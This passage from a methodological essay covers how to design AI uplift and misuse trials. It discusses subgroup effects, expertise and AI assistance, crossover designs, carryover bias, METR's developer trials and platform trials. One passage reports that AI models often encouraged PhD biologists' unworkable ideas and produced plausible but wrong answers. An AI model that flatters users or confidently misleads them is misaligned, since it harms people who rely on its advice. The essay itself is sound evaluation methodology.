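The analysis of intensity of LLM use was also unplanned. It can't show an interaction, because participants in the internet arm had no LLM use to compare. The YouTube analysis has a different problem, because participants searched YouTube after they had been assigned to an arm. Schandelmaier and colleagues illustrate the danger with a trial of intensive insulin treatment in hospital. Among patients who spent less than three days in intensive care, treated patients died more often than controls, while among those who stayed longer, treated patients died less often. But the treatment shortened stays, so a control patient had to be healthier to leave within three days. Having an LLM may similarly change who turns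 to YouTube, and heavy YouTube users in the LLM arm might be the people who found the LLM unhelpful.

Even the planned traits were measured imperfectly. Participants filled in the baseline surveys in the fifth session, after several days in their assigned arms, and 127 of the 153 took the reasoning test at the end of the study. A few days with a chatbot could affect how people describe their earlier experience with LLMs, but is unlikely to change their reasoning ability much.

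The result for prior LLM experience has the lowest P value of the four. But if someone used it to claim that LLMs help less experienced users more, the claim would score poorly on ICEMAN.

| ICEMAN question | Answer (author's own) | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted? | The trait was in the plan, but the paper gives no predicted direction | Lower |
| Earlier evidence? | The paper cites none for this interaction | Lower |
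| Chance unlikely? | No, since P = 0.12 | Much lower |
| Few moderators tested? | Four, in an exploratory analysis with no stated correction | Lower |
| Arbitrary cut-off avoided? | Yes, the analysis used the whole scale | Higher |

I would rate the claim's overall credibility as very low, which means a probability below 25%. That doesn't make the opposite claim, that prior experience has no influence, more credible. Schandelmaier and colleagues designed ICEMAN for claims that an interaction exists, and they note that claims that none exists would need different criteria.

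### The case for looking at subgroups anyway

Caution about subgroups can lead people to treat the average effect as if it applied to everyone, which is also a mistake. Kent and colleagues argue that the well-known weaknesses of subgroup analysis have encouraged doctors to do this. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* points out that some patients may benefit from a treatment even when the trial finds no benefit overall.

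This mistake could be serious in misuse assessment. Suppose that an LLM adds 40 percentage points to the success rate of one novice in 20 and takes 2 points from everyone else's. The average gain is a tenth of a point, and a trial the size of Active Site's would include about eight of the people who gain. If attackers were a random sample of novices, the average would correctly predict the number of extra successes. But if half of the attackers were people who gain, for instance because such people are more likely to attempt an attack, the average gain among attackers would be 19 points.

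Weak evidence of an interaction, like an unvalidated surrogate, can be enough to act on if missing a danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. An interaction with a 30% chance of being real could then justify precautions, even though its ICEMAN rating would be low.

I think this argument justifies investigating subgroups, but not acting on every alarming result. Someone who tests 20 unrelated traits at the 0.05 level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, so a developer who reacted to every such result would restrict nearly every model. It would be better to use a suggestive result to decide whom to recruit for the next study. Temporary safeguards may make sense in the meantime if they impose little burden.

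### Partial remedies

The easiest remedy is to choose one or two moderators before the trial and state which group should gain more. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* notes that guidelines consistently recommend limiting subgroups to those with earlier evidence or a strong rationale. For AI, research on how prior knowledge affects learning gives a rationale for testing expertise as a moderator, as the next section explains. Predicting a direction also allows a one-sided test, which cuts the required sample by about a fifth at 80% power.

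Recruitment can help more. Active Site's researchers stratified participants only by whether they preferred morning or afternoon sessions, so that there was enough laboratory space. To test whether AI's effect depends on biology experience, they could have recruited equal numbers of complete beginners and people with a year of laboratory work, then randomised within each group. Equal groups avoid the extra loss of precision from small subgroups, and groups that differ more in experience should show a larger interaction if there is one. If doubling the difference in experience doubles the interaction, the study needs only a quarter as many people. Recruiting this way would make the overall average describe an artificial mixture of people, so researchers would have to reweight it to match the population they care about.

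Partial pooling makes better use of small groups. It moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves noisy estimates furthest. The weight on a group's own estimate is

τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups and SE is the standard error of the group's estimate. Suppose that the overall gain is 14 points, one group's estimated gain is 30 points with a standard error of 11, and τ is 5. The weight is about 0.17, so the pooled estimate for that group is about 17 points. Hong and colleagues used partial pooling across their five tasks. It protects against false alarms, but it can also hide a small group that really does gain 30 points. The result depends heavily on τ, which a trial with only a few groups can't estimate well.

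Researchers can also test each person on several tasks, because the average depends less on luck than a single result does. If results on any two tasks correlate at 0.4, as the Active Site plan assumed for cell culture and virus production, the average of five tasks has 52% of the variance of a single result. A study would then need about half as many people for the same precision. This works only if the moderator has a similar influence on all the tasks. Testing each person both with and without AI can reduce the number of people needed further, though it creates other problems.

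No single trial is likely to be large enough to detect modest interactions, so researchers will probably have to combine several. Four trials the size of Active Site's would together have about the 600 people needed to detect an interaction as large as the main effect that trial was designed to detect. Kent and colleagues recommend pooling the records of individual participants. *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis* warns that researchers must separate differences within trials from differences between them. For instance, if one trial gave beginners a 2025 model and another gave biologists a 2026 model, a larger gain in the second could come from the biologists' training or from the better model. It is safer to estimate the interaction within each trial first and then average the estimates, which requires every trial to include both beginners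 and biologists and to measure their experience in the same way.

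## Expertise and AI assistance: who gains and who is hindered

Educational psychologists have spent about seventy years looking for traits that determine which kind of teaching suits which learner. Most traits gave unreliable results, but prior knowledge has been fairly reliable. Prior knowledge also matters a great deal in a misuse study, because a developer needs to know whether an AI system mainly helps beginners, who are numerous, or trained people, who start much closer to success.

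### Aptitude-treatment interactions

In an aptitude-treatment interaction, how well a treatment works depends on a characteristic of the person receiving it. The psychologist Lee Cronbach made the idea famous in a 1957 address to the American Psychological Association. At the time, experimenters compared the average results of treatments, while a separate group of psychologists studied differences between people. In *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach (1975) recalled urging the two groups to combine their approaches.

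One of his examples in 1957 was an experiment in Vienna in which some children watched a film about a boy and his toy elephant at the zoo, and others read the words of the soundtrack. On average, both groups understood the story about equally well. The averages didn't show that scores on a general mental test correlated much more strongly with learning from the film (0.77) than with learning from the text (0.30).

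Cronbach and his colleague Richard Snow reviewed the research in a 1977 book. According to Snow's *Research on Aptitudes* (1976), they used the word "aptitude" for anything about a person that helps predict how well they will do with a particular treatment, including knowledge, personality and, in basketball, height. They concluded that interactions certainly exist, but that few were well understood and none was ready for use in teaching.

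One problem was that researchers used broad labels for both people and treatments. In one study, independent-minded college students did better when their psychology instructor encouraged independence, while conforming students did better in his more structured classes. Other researchers found a similar match between anxious students and teacher-led classes, but it was unclear whether "structured" and "teacher-led" meant the same thing. Snow reports that when a later study varied structure and student participation separately, the results were more complicated than the original theory allowed.

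Psychotherapy researchers had the same difficulty when they tried to match patients with therapies. Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, found very few replicated interactions. They blamed vague theories, imprecise measurement, and the habit of splitting a continuous trait into "high" and "low", but also thought that strong interactions might be rare. Samples were also too small. Cronbach and Snow recommended about 100 people per treatment, while a fairly typical therapy trial divided 116 patients among four treatments. Even a trial with 100 people per treatment is large enough only for large interactions. It would almost always detect a gap like the one in Vienna, but it would detect a gap between correlations of 0.30 and 0.50 only about 39% of the time.

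### The expertise reversal effect

The expertise reversal effect is the finding that guidance which helps novices can fail to help people who know more, or can hinder them. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an example in which novices learned more from extracts of Shakespeare when each line came with a modern translation and an explanation, while Shakespeare experts learned more from the original text alone.

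*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) attributes the effect to working memory, which can hold only a little new information at once. A beginner looking at a wiring diagram has to keep track of each component separately, which may use up all of that capacity. Notes on the diagram reduce the load by explaining how the parts fit together. An experienced electrician recognises a familiar circuit as a single unit and has capacity to spare. Having to read the notes and match them with what she already knows uses some of that capacity and teaches her nothing.

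Kalyuga and his colleagues tested this by training novices and comparing diagrams with and without notes as their skill grew. At first, the notes raised scores on a fault-finding test by 1.89 standard deviations. After intensive training, the notes lowered scores by 0.88. Both effects are very large, but the groups were small (17 people in the first comparison and 30 in the later one). In another of their experiments, worked examples improved beginners' programming of relay circuits by 0.90 standard deviations, and the benefit shrank to 0.23 after training.

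The most recent meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), pooled 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants and gives more moderate figures. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that greater support raised learning by 0.505 standard deviations among people with little prior knowledge and lowered it by 0.428 among people with a lot. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical novice given more support would score at about the 69th percentile of novices given less, and a typical knowledgeable learner would score at about the 33rd percentile of similar learners given less. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

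These results apply only loosely to AI. In this research, an "expert" is anyone fluent at one narrow kind of task, even a schoolchild, so the findings don't describe a professional virologist. The experiments also measured what people had learned from fixed materials, whereas an uplift study usually scores work that people do with the AI still available. Finally, Kalyuga expects the most interference when people can't avoid the redundant material, but an expert can ignore a chatbot or ask it only about what she doesn't know. An assistant that fills the screen with unrequested suggestions would be a closer match to the annotated diagram.

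### Three patterns that are easy to confuse

A graph of success rate against skill could have one line for people without AI and another for people with it. The table gives invented success rates for the two ends of each line.

| Pattern | Novices without AI, then with it | Experts without AI, then with it | Shape of the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices gain more | 30%, 60% | 80%, 85% | The AI line starts far above the other, and they nearly meet |
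| Experts gain more | 30%, 35% | 80%, 95% | The lines start close together and spread apart |
| Experts are hindered | 30%, 60% | 80%, 70% | The AI line starts above the other and crosses below it |

AI narrows the gap between novices and experts both when it helps novices more and when it hinders experts, so people often treat evidence of the first as evidence of the second. An employer who made this mistake would take a useful tool away from the best staff. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers need results for both novices and experts, each with and without AI. Smith and Sechrest make the same point about therapies. Many claims about AI and expertise lack at least one of these four results.

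The best-known example of novices gaining more is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The company did not randomise access, so the estimates depend on comparing agents who got the assistant earlier with those who got it later, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

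There is less evidence that experts gain more. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that PhD-level biologists using Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than biologists with only the internet. This shows that experts gained, but there was no matching group of novices, so it can't show that they gained more than novices would.

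*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft released in June 2026 by Alp Sungu of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues, compared the effects of AI assistance across teachers of different skill levels. The trial involved 193 teachers in a Turkish chain of private schools with more than 2,800 pupils. The researchers randomly chose which teachers would get a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. Over ten weeks, the teachers used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Boston 25 News reports that the assistant did not change pupils' average scores on externally run exams. But among pupils of weaker teachers, both scores and confidence fell. The assistant therefore left scores among pupils of stronger teachers unchanged, or perhaps raised them slightly.

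Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revise what the AI gives them, while weaker teachers use it as it is. That is plausible, but the researchers did not watch lessons or examine the materials. They also classified teachers by their pupils' earlier marks, so some of the "weaker teachers" may have been good teachers with struggling pupils. Such pupils might suffer more from dull worksheets, regardless of who teaches them. Teachers in the control arm could use other AI tools, which probably made the measured harm smaller than it would be in a comparison with no AI.

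In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. The trial included no novices, so we can't tell whether expertise was the reason.

### Novices who beat experts but not the model

The novice study by Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, compared novices with experts as well as with other novices. Its headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. Novices with LLMs beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

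| Test | Novices with LLMs | Experts without LLMs | LLMs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 27.7% | 22.2% | 55% to 61% (later models) |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |

The score range for later models on the virology test comes from Hindustan Times. The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, while experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. More importantly, the study has results for novices with and without an LLM, but for experts only without one. It therefore shows that AI can lift novices above unaided experts on written questions, but not whether experts would gain more or less than novices from the same models.

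On most of the tests, novices would have scored higher if they had copied the best model's answers. About 83% of them tried to verify the LLMs' output, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, on which novices with LLMs scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. That advantage is doubtful because a few participants found the questions online.

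### Can novices judge what an LLM tells them?

Hong and colleagues suggest that expertise helps explain why good benchmark scores did not lead to more completions in the Active Site laboratory trial. Unlike experts, novices may not know what to ask next, how to ask it precisely, or when an answer is wrong or incomplete. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

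Zhang and colleagues' results show that a novice's poor judgement need not matter much if the model is usually right and the task requires only an answer, which the novice can hand in without understanding it. In a laboratory, someone has to carry out the advice, and an early mistake may go unnoticed for days. Novices' poor judgement should therefore hinder them most on tasks where models often go wrong and feedback is slow. This fits the Active Site results, since LLMs seemed to help with cell culture, where they gave usable step-by-step instructions, but not with cloning, where they often supplied wrong DNA sequences. However, this explanation was fitted to two tasks after the results were known, so it needs a fresh test.

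But if judgement were the main obstacle, participants with more biology experience should have gained more from the LLMs. Their estimated gain was slightly smaller, though the estimate was very imprecise and nobody with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience could join. Even real expertise doesn't guarantee good judgement. All the protocols that PhD-level biologists wrote with Anthropic's models contained errors that would have made the experiment fail. When the biologists proposed an unworkable idea, the models' replies often encouraged it.

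An alternative explanation for small gains is that the task left little room for improvement. If 98% of people already succeed, even a perfect assistant can add only two percentage points. This may well apply to the best customer-support agents, because the researchers believe the assistant spread able agents' practices to the others. It can't explain the Active Site result, because more than 93% of the internet arm failed to complete the three core tasks, and about 45% failed even in cell culture. It also can't explain the losses among the Turkish pupils, since a lack of room for improvement can prevent a gain but can't cause a loss.

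The opposite problem is more likely in the Active Site trial. One very hard step could have kept completions low, no matter how well novices judged an LLM's advice on the other steps.

A ceiling effect can also hide a large benefit to experts. If AI raises success from 40% to 60% among novices and from 90% to 98% among experts, novices gain more percentage points, but AI has prevented a third of the novices' failures and four fifths of the experts'. Researchers could check for this by giving experts a harder version of the task, on which about half of them fail without AI. They could also test judgement directly by inserting known errors into a model's answers on a harmless task and counting how many novices and experts notice the errors before acting on the answers.

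### Measuring expertise in an uplift study

Knowing biology and knowing how to use an LLM are different skills, and researchers should measure both before assigning participants to arms. Torres told Hindustan Times that the field lacks good data on whether AI most helps people with laboratory experience or "AI power users". If all the biologists in a trial are also heavy LLM users, no analysis can separate the effects of the two skills. Researchers would need to recruit some biologists who rarely use LLMs and some practised LLM users who know little biology.

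Measures of biology expertise and AI skill should both be specific to the task. A job title is a poor measure of expertise, since a virologist may never have cloned DNA. Hours spent with chatbots are also a poor measure of skill, because someone can use one every day without learning to catch its mistakes. A short test in which participants use an LLM to solve a problem outside biology with a known answer would be better. Researchers can also give a random half of the participants extra LLM training to test whether AI skill itself causes larger gains. They can't randomly assign biology expertise in the same way, so if experts and novices gain different amounts, some other difference between the groups may be the cause.

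Extrapolating from novices to experts is risky even when the results for novices are clear. Smith and Sechrest give a hypothetical case in which two therapies work equally well for therapists with two years' experience, but one works better for therapists with four. If the same trend held below two years, the other therapy would work better for complete beginners.

A similar calculation for AI can be made by supposing that an LLM adds 20 percentage points to the success rate of people with no laboratory experience and 15 points for people with two weeks of it. A straight line through those results predicts no gain after eight weeks and a loss of 110 points after a year, which is impossible because a success rate can't fall by more than 100 points. The gain might instead level off, or rise again once people know enough to catch the model's mistakes. To find out, researchers have to recruit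 people at three or more levels of experience, such as complete beginners, students with a year in a laboratory and working scientists, and assign some at each level to work without AI.

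## Crossover designs: testing the same person with and without AI

Comparing beginners with biologists, each with and without AI, takes many participants, partly because people differ so much in ability that chance can easily put the better ones in one arm. Researchers can remove much of this noise by testing each person both with and without AI. In a crossover trial, every participant receives all the treatments, in random order. The simplest version has two periods, with half of the participants using AI in the first and the other half using it in the second.

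Both orders are necessary because the periods may differ for reasons unrelated to the treatment. *Crossover trials* gives the example of two headache drugs. If every patient took drug A first and drug B second, a change in the weather between the periods could look like a difference between the drugs.

Crossover designs are common in medicine. *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials* (Mills, Chan and colleagues, 2009) found 526 randomised trials from one month in a medical database, of which 116 were crossovers. The median crossover had only 15 participants.

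Some AI researchers instead give each person many small tasks and toss a coin before each one to decide whether the person may use AI. Like a two-period crossover, this design compares people with themselves, but it has different weaknesses. People move back and forth between the conditions unpredictably, whereas in a two-period crossover they switch once.

### How many people a crossover saves

Let σ be the standard deviation of scores in either condition, and r the correlation between a person's score with AI and the same person's score without it. In a parallel trial, where each of N people works in only one of two equal arms, the estimated effect has the standard error of 2σ/√N given earlier, and so a variance of 4σ²/N. In a crossover, researchers subtract each person's score without AI from the score with it. The variance of that difference is σ² + σ² − 2rσ², or 2σ²(1 − r), so the variance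 of the average over n people is

2σ²(1 − r)/n

The two variances are equal when

n = N × (1 − r)/2

If r, the correlation between a person's two scores, is 0.6, a crossover with 20 people is as precise as a parallel trial with 100. Even if r were zero, the crossover would need only 50 people, because each person supplies two scores. The rest of the saving comes from removing stable differences in talent between people. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes the same two sources of saving. Each participant works twice, so the 20 people need 40 sessions, compared with 100 in the parallel trial.

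The formula also applies to interactions. If a comparison of AI's effects on beginners and biologists needs 600 people in parallel arms, a crossover with the same correlation would need 120.

The correlation may be lower than 0.6 in an uplift study, because if AI helps weak participants most, people will rank differently with AI than without it. The formula is also a poor guide to pass-or-fail tasks that almost everyone fails, as in the Active Site laboratory trial, because someone who fails both with and without AI provides no information about which condition is better.

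### Carryover

The saving depends on the first period not changing the results of the second in a way that depends on which treatment came first. Carryover is the influence of an earlier condition on performance in a later one. To see its effect, let μ be the average score without AI in the first period, s the amount by which a person is better or worse than average, and τ the effect of AI. Let π be the change that everyone experiences in the second period, for instance from practice or fatigue. Finally, let λ₁ be what carries over from AI into a later period without it, and λ₂ what carries over in the other direction. Leaving out random error, the scores are:

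| Order | First period | Second period | Score with AI minus score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | μ + s + τ | μ + s + π + λ₁ | τ − π − λ₁ |
| Control first | μ + s | μ + s + π + τ + λ₂ | τ + π + λ₂ |

Averaging the two differences in the last column gives the estimated effect:

τ − (λ₁ − λ₂)/2

A crossover design cancels out differences in talent and the effect of practice, but it cancels carryover only if carryover is the same in both directions. Suppose that people average 40 points without AI, AI adds 20, and practice adds 4 in the second period. Suppose also that working with AI first teaches people something that adds 10 points to their later score without AI, while working without AI first has no carryover effect. The AI-first group averages 60 and then 54, a difference of 6 in favour of AI. The control-first group averages 40 and then 64, a difference of 24. The average difference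 is 15, which understates AI's true effect by 5 points.

Adding participants would not reduce this error and would make the result misleadingly precise. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 and r is 0.6, the 95% confidence interval contains the true effect about 76% of the time with 20 people but only about 20% of the time with 100, because the interval is narrower but still centred on the wrong value.

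*Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* uses a similar model, but with carryover only from the active treatment into the control period. That is a natural assumption when the control is a placebo, which has no lasting effect. In an uplift study, the control can carry over too, because people learn from working through a task with a search engine. Carryover from AI can also be negative. Students in the Turkish mathematics trial who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse without it than students who had never had it. In a crossover, a loss like that would make AI look more helpful than it was. Researchers may therefore not know in advance whether carryover will raise or lower their estimate.

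Drug researchers usually deal with carryover by adding a washout period, a gap between treatments during which the first drug leaves the body. *A randomised crossover trial of daridorexant* tested a sleeping drug and used a crossover design because insomnia is a long-term condition and the drug was expected to relieve it for a short time, not cure it. Patients could therefore return to roughly their original state before the second treatment.

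Knowledge has no equivalent of a washout. StatTools' *Cross Over Trials Explained* warns that an educational intervention may change people more permanently. A gap between conditions helps only to the extent that people forget, and the Middlebury students kept more than half of their test-score advantage after a week. A novice who has learned to keep cells sterile may remember how for months. During a wait that long, participants can drop out or learn from other sources. They may also keep notes, saved conversations and working code, though researchers can take these away.

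### Why testing for carryover doesn't solve the problem

In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed testing for carryover before choosing which data to analyze. Researchers use both periods unless they find carryover, in which case they use only the first, which no earlier treatment can have affected. The test adds up each person's two scores and compares the totals between people who had AI first and people who had it second. In the model above, both groups' totals include the AI effect once and the practice effect once, so any systematic difference between them is λ₁ − λ₂.

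Differences in talent don't cancel in the totals as they do in the subtraction, which weakens the test. With 20 people and the figures used above, it has only about a 17% chance of detecting the 10-point carryover, even at a lenient significance threshold of 10%. About five times out of six, researchers would find no significant carryover and use the biased estimate.

Peter Freeman identified a deeper problem in 1989. If AI has no effect and nothing carries over, but chance puts the most capable people in the AI-first group, that group's totals will be higher. The researchers may then conclude that there is carryover and use only the first-period scores. Because the more capable group had the AI in that period, the AI appears to help. The procedure therefore tends to discard the second period just when the first is most misleading. With a correlation of 0.6 between each person's two scores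 and a 10% threshold for carryover, a nominal 5% test of AI's effect gives a false positive about 8.5% of the time. The confidence intervals have the same flaw, and *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (2011) examines whether longer sequences of treatments avoid it.

Researchers continued to use the two-stage procedure anyway. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, a trial of a dementia drug, tested for carryover by comparing patients' scores just before each treatment period. It found carryover on a calculation test and used only the first period for that measure, but used both periods for two other tests. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complained that the procedure was still in use more than 30 years after Freeman's paper, and used a simulation to show again why it is unacceptable.

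Stephen Senn advises running a crossover only when researchers know enough about the treatment to rule out important carryover beforehand. According to StatTools, he considers elaborate mathematical corrections unnecessary and doubts that they reliably identify carryover. Researchers can estimate how long a drug stays in the body, but with AI they would have to judge how much of what a person learns from one task helps with the next. In many uplift tasks, people plainly learn a lot that they can reuse.

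### The Harvard physics tutor

A trial of an AI tutor reduced this problem by using a different lesson in each period. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the trial, in which Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and their colleagues tested 194 students in an introductory physics course. In the first week, one group had a lesson in class with an instructor while the other studied the same material at home with the tutor. The following week, the groups switched methods and studied a new lesson. If scores on the two lessons correlated at 0.6, a parallel trial would have needed 970 students for the same precision.

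In the version published in 2025, the median score after the lesson was 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class, according to Playtech's *AI la facultate*. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about an hour in class.

Carryover is unlikely to explain the tutor's whole one-point lead. By the formula above, it could do so only if λ₁ − λ₂ were minus 2. Students who had used the tutor would have to do about two points worse in the next week's class, relative to any carryover from the class to the tutor. That would be a very large loss from one lesson at home. If they instead arrived better prepared, the trial understated the tutor's advantage.

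The comparison is also limited because the arms differed in place and pace as well as in who taught, and the tests measured only immediate learning. Exam questions on the two lessons months later could still have compared retention, since every student had learned one lesson each way. But the researchers could not have used overall exam marks to judge the tutor's long-term effect, because after the second week every student had used it, leaving no comparison group. Giving everyone a turn with the tutor was an advantage for the students.

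### METR's trial of experienced programmers

METR used the other within-person design, which randomises tasks. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Listing the tasks first prevented developers from appearing more productive with AI simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

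The outcome was the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The result applies to the tools of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

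Randomising each task gives some protection against carryover. In a two-period crossover, the period without AI follows either nothing or a period with AI, so any lasting effect of AI changes only the control scores. When each task is randomised independently, the previous task is equally likely to have involved AI whether or not the current one does. If what the developer learned from it helps equally in both conditions, the effect cancels out. But the protection was incomplete in METR's trial, because the developers chose the order of their tasks after learning the assignments and sometimes worked on several at once. Even with a random order, the trial would compare work with and without AI only for developers who use it on about half of their tasks. It wouldn't show how the same developers would work after months of using AI for everything, or for nothing.

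### When developers would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, coding agents such as Claude Code had become common, and many developers did not want to do half of their work without them. METR (2026) reports that some declined to take part, and that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more reluctant.

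| Group of developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Tossing a coin to decide which tasks are done with AI makes the comparison fair among the tasks developers submit, but it doesn't correct for bias in which tasks they choose to submit. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. With AI, six still take two hours and four take half an hour, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers will measure a fall from 14 hours to 12.5 on the remaining seven, a saving of only 11%.

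Another problem arose after randomisation, when some developers were less likely to finish the tasks assigned to be done without AI. One developer finished none of them. The completed tasks in the two conditions may therefore differ in difficulty, which randomisation was supposed to prevent. Task times also became unreliable, because people who used agents often worked on something else while they waited.

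METR therefore considers its estimates a poor guide to the true effect and probably a lower bound on the speedup. It thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says the trial is very weak evidence of how much more.

METR is considering several changes to the design. Shorter, better-paid experiments should persuade more developers to accept working without AI. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would make the experiment less realistic. METR could also randomise by developer instead of by task, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce selective submission of tasks, but it would deter even more of the people who rely on AI. It would also reduce statistical power, because researchers could no longer compare people with themselves.

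Besides trials, METR plans to use observational data, tests of AI agents working alone, and questionnaires. According to TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*, technical employees in a METR survey published in May 2026 thought AI had made them roughly twice as valuable to their organisations. Such answers call for caution because developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

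Participants in a misuse study with fixed tasks couldn't withhold tasks, but their reluctance to work without AI could still distort a crossover. Those who lose AI halfway may quit or stop trying, while those who gain it have a new reason to stay. Researchers would then lose the control scores of the people who depended on AI most.

### Four remedies and where they fit

The table compares four ways of reducing these problems. It shows how many people each one needs to match a plain parallel trial of 100 people, if a person's two scores correlate at 0.6.

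| Design | People | Main cost | Uplift tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover with matched but different tasks | 20 | Writing and piloting tasks of equal difficulty | Short problems on a screen that share few skills |
| Control first for everyone | 20 | Practice counts as uplift | Pilots, and tasks at which people barely improve with practice |
| First-period data only | 100 | The second period adds nothing to the main estimate | Studies that offer everyone AI later to attract volunteers |
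| Parallel arms with a baseline score | 64 | An extra test for everyone | Long tasks that teach lasting skills, including laboratory work |

Matched tasks stop people from reusing an answer, but not from reusing a method. A person who has broken into one practice network with an LLM's help may know how to approach the next. Researchers can reduce this by making the tasks less alike, such as by using a different kind of security flaw in each, but this usually makes a person's two scores less closely correlated. If the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the study needs 35 people instead of 20, which is still far fewer than if each person were tested in only one condition. The design works well for short factual questions on unrelated subjects. Researchers should also vary which task people do with AI, so that an unexpectedly easy task does not favour one condition.

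Putting the control period first for everyone prevents AI from affecting the control scores. But with no group using AI first, the effect of practice no longer cancels out. In the earlier example, the average would rise from 40 to 64, and the researchers would report an effect of 24 points instead of 20. If they are confident that the first period can only improve later performance, they can treat the result as an upper limit on uplift. A small, inexpensive pilot with this design could help rule out a large effect, though it couldn't confirm one.

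Using only first-period data turns a crossover into a parallel trial. This is sound if researchers decide on it before seeing any results, because Freeman's objection is to basing that decision on a carryover test. But a crossover planned for 20 people then has only ten in each arm, and the standard error more than doubles. Researchers can still use the second period to study separately how people cope after losing AI.

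For longer tasks, a baseline score is usually the best option. Everyone first does a similar task without AI, and the researchers then randomly assign half of them to have AI for the main task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring baseline task performance before assignment and adjusting for it in the analysis. Any practice from the baseline task carries over equally into both arms. A baseline score that correlates at r with the final score accounts for r² of its variance, so the trial needs only 1 − r² times as many people, or 64 instead of 100 when r is 0.6. At that correlation, the design also reduces total participant time if the baseline task takes less than about 56% as long as the main one.

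Active Site could have given participants a short pipetting test before assigning them to groups, since the other laboratory tasks rely on pipetting and staff can score its accuracy on a continuous scale. How much this would have reduced the required sample depends on the correlation between test scores and project completion, which nobody has measured. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the sample by only 9%, and even a good test of skill may not correlate much more strongly than that when fewer than one person in ten completes the project.

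## Platform trials: testing new AI models as they appear

Even an efficient trial can be out of date by the time its results come out. Four frontier models launched during the Active Site trial of laboratory novices, and its results appeared in February 2026, 195 days after participants first got access to GPT-5. According to METR, AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release.

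### How new models changed the treatment

Participants in the LLM arm had GPT-5 for only the last 16 days of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. They could switch between models at any time. Hong and colleagues report that OpenAI's models generated 41.7% of the text, Google's 32.6% and Anthropic's 25.7%.

The trial can't isolate the effect of GPT-5. When the model became available on 7 August, participants already had six weeks of practice and were working on different tasks, so any change in their results after that date could be due to practice or the new tasks. A difference between participants who preferred GPT-5 and those who preferred Claude could be due to differences between the people. The trial's results help judge what novices could do with the AI available that summer, but not whether one new model needs stronger safeguards.

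Researchers could avoid this by keeping the set of models fixed. Some of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to guarantee access to a fixed version of a model, called a snapshot, for the length of a study. Keeping the models fixed gives a clearer answer, but newer models may already have replaced the ones tested. When new drugs keep appearing, medical researchers can instead add each one as its own arm in a trial that is already running.

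### RECOVERY: one protocol and one control arm

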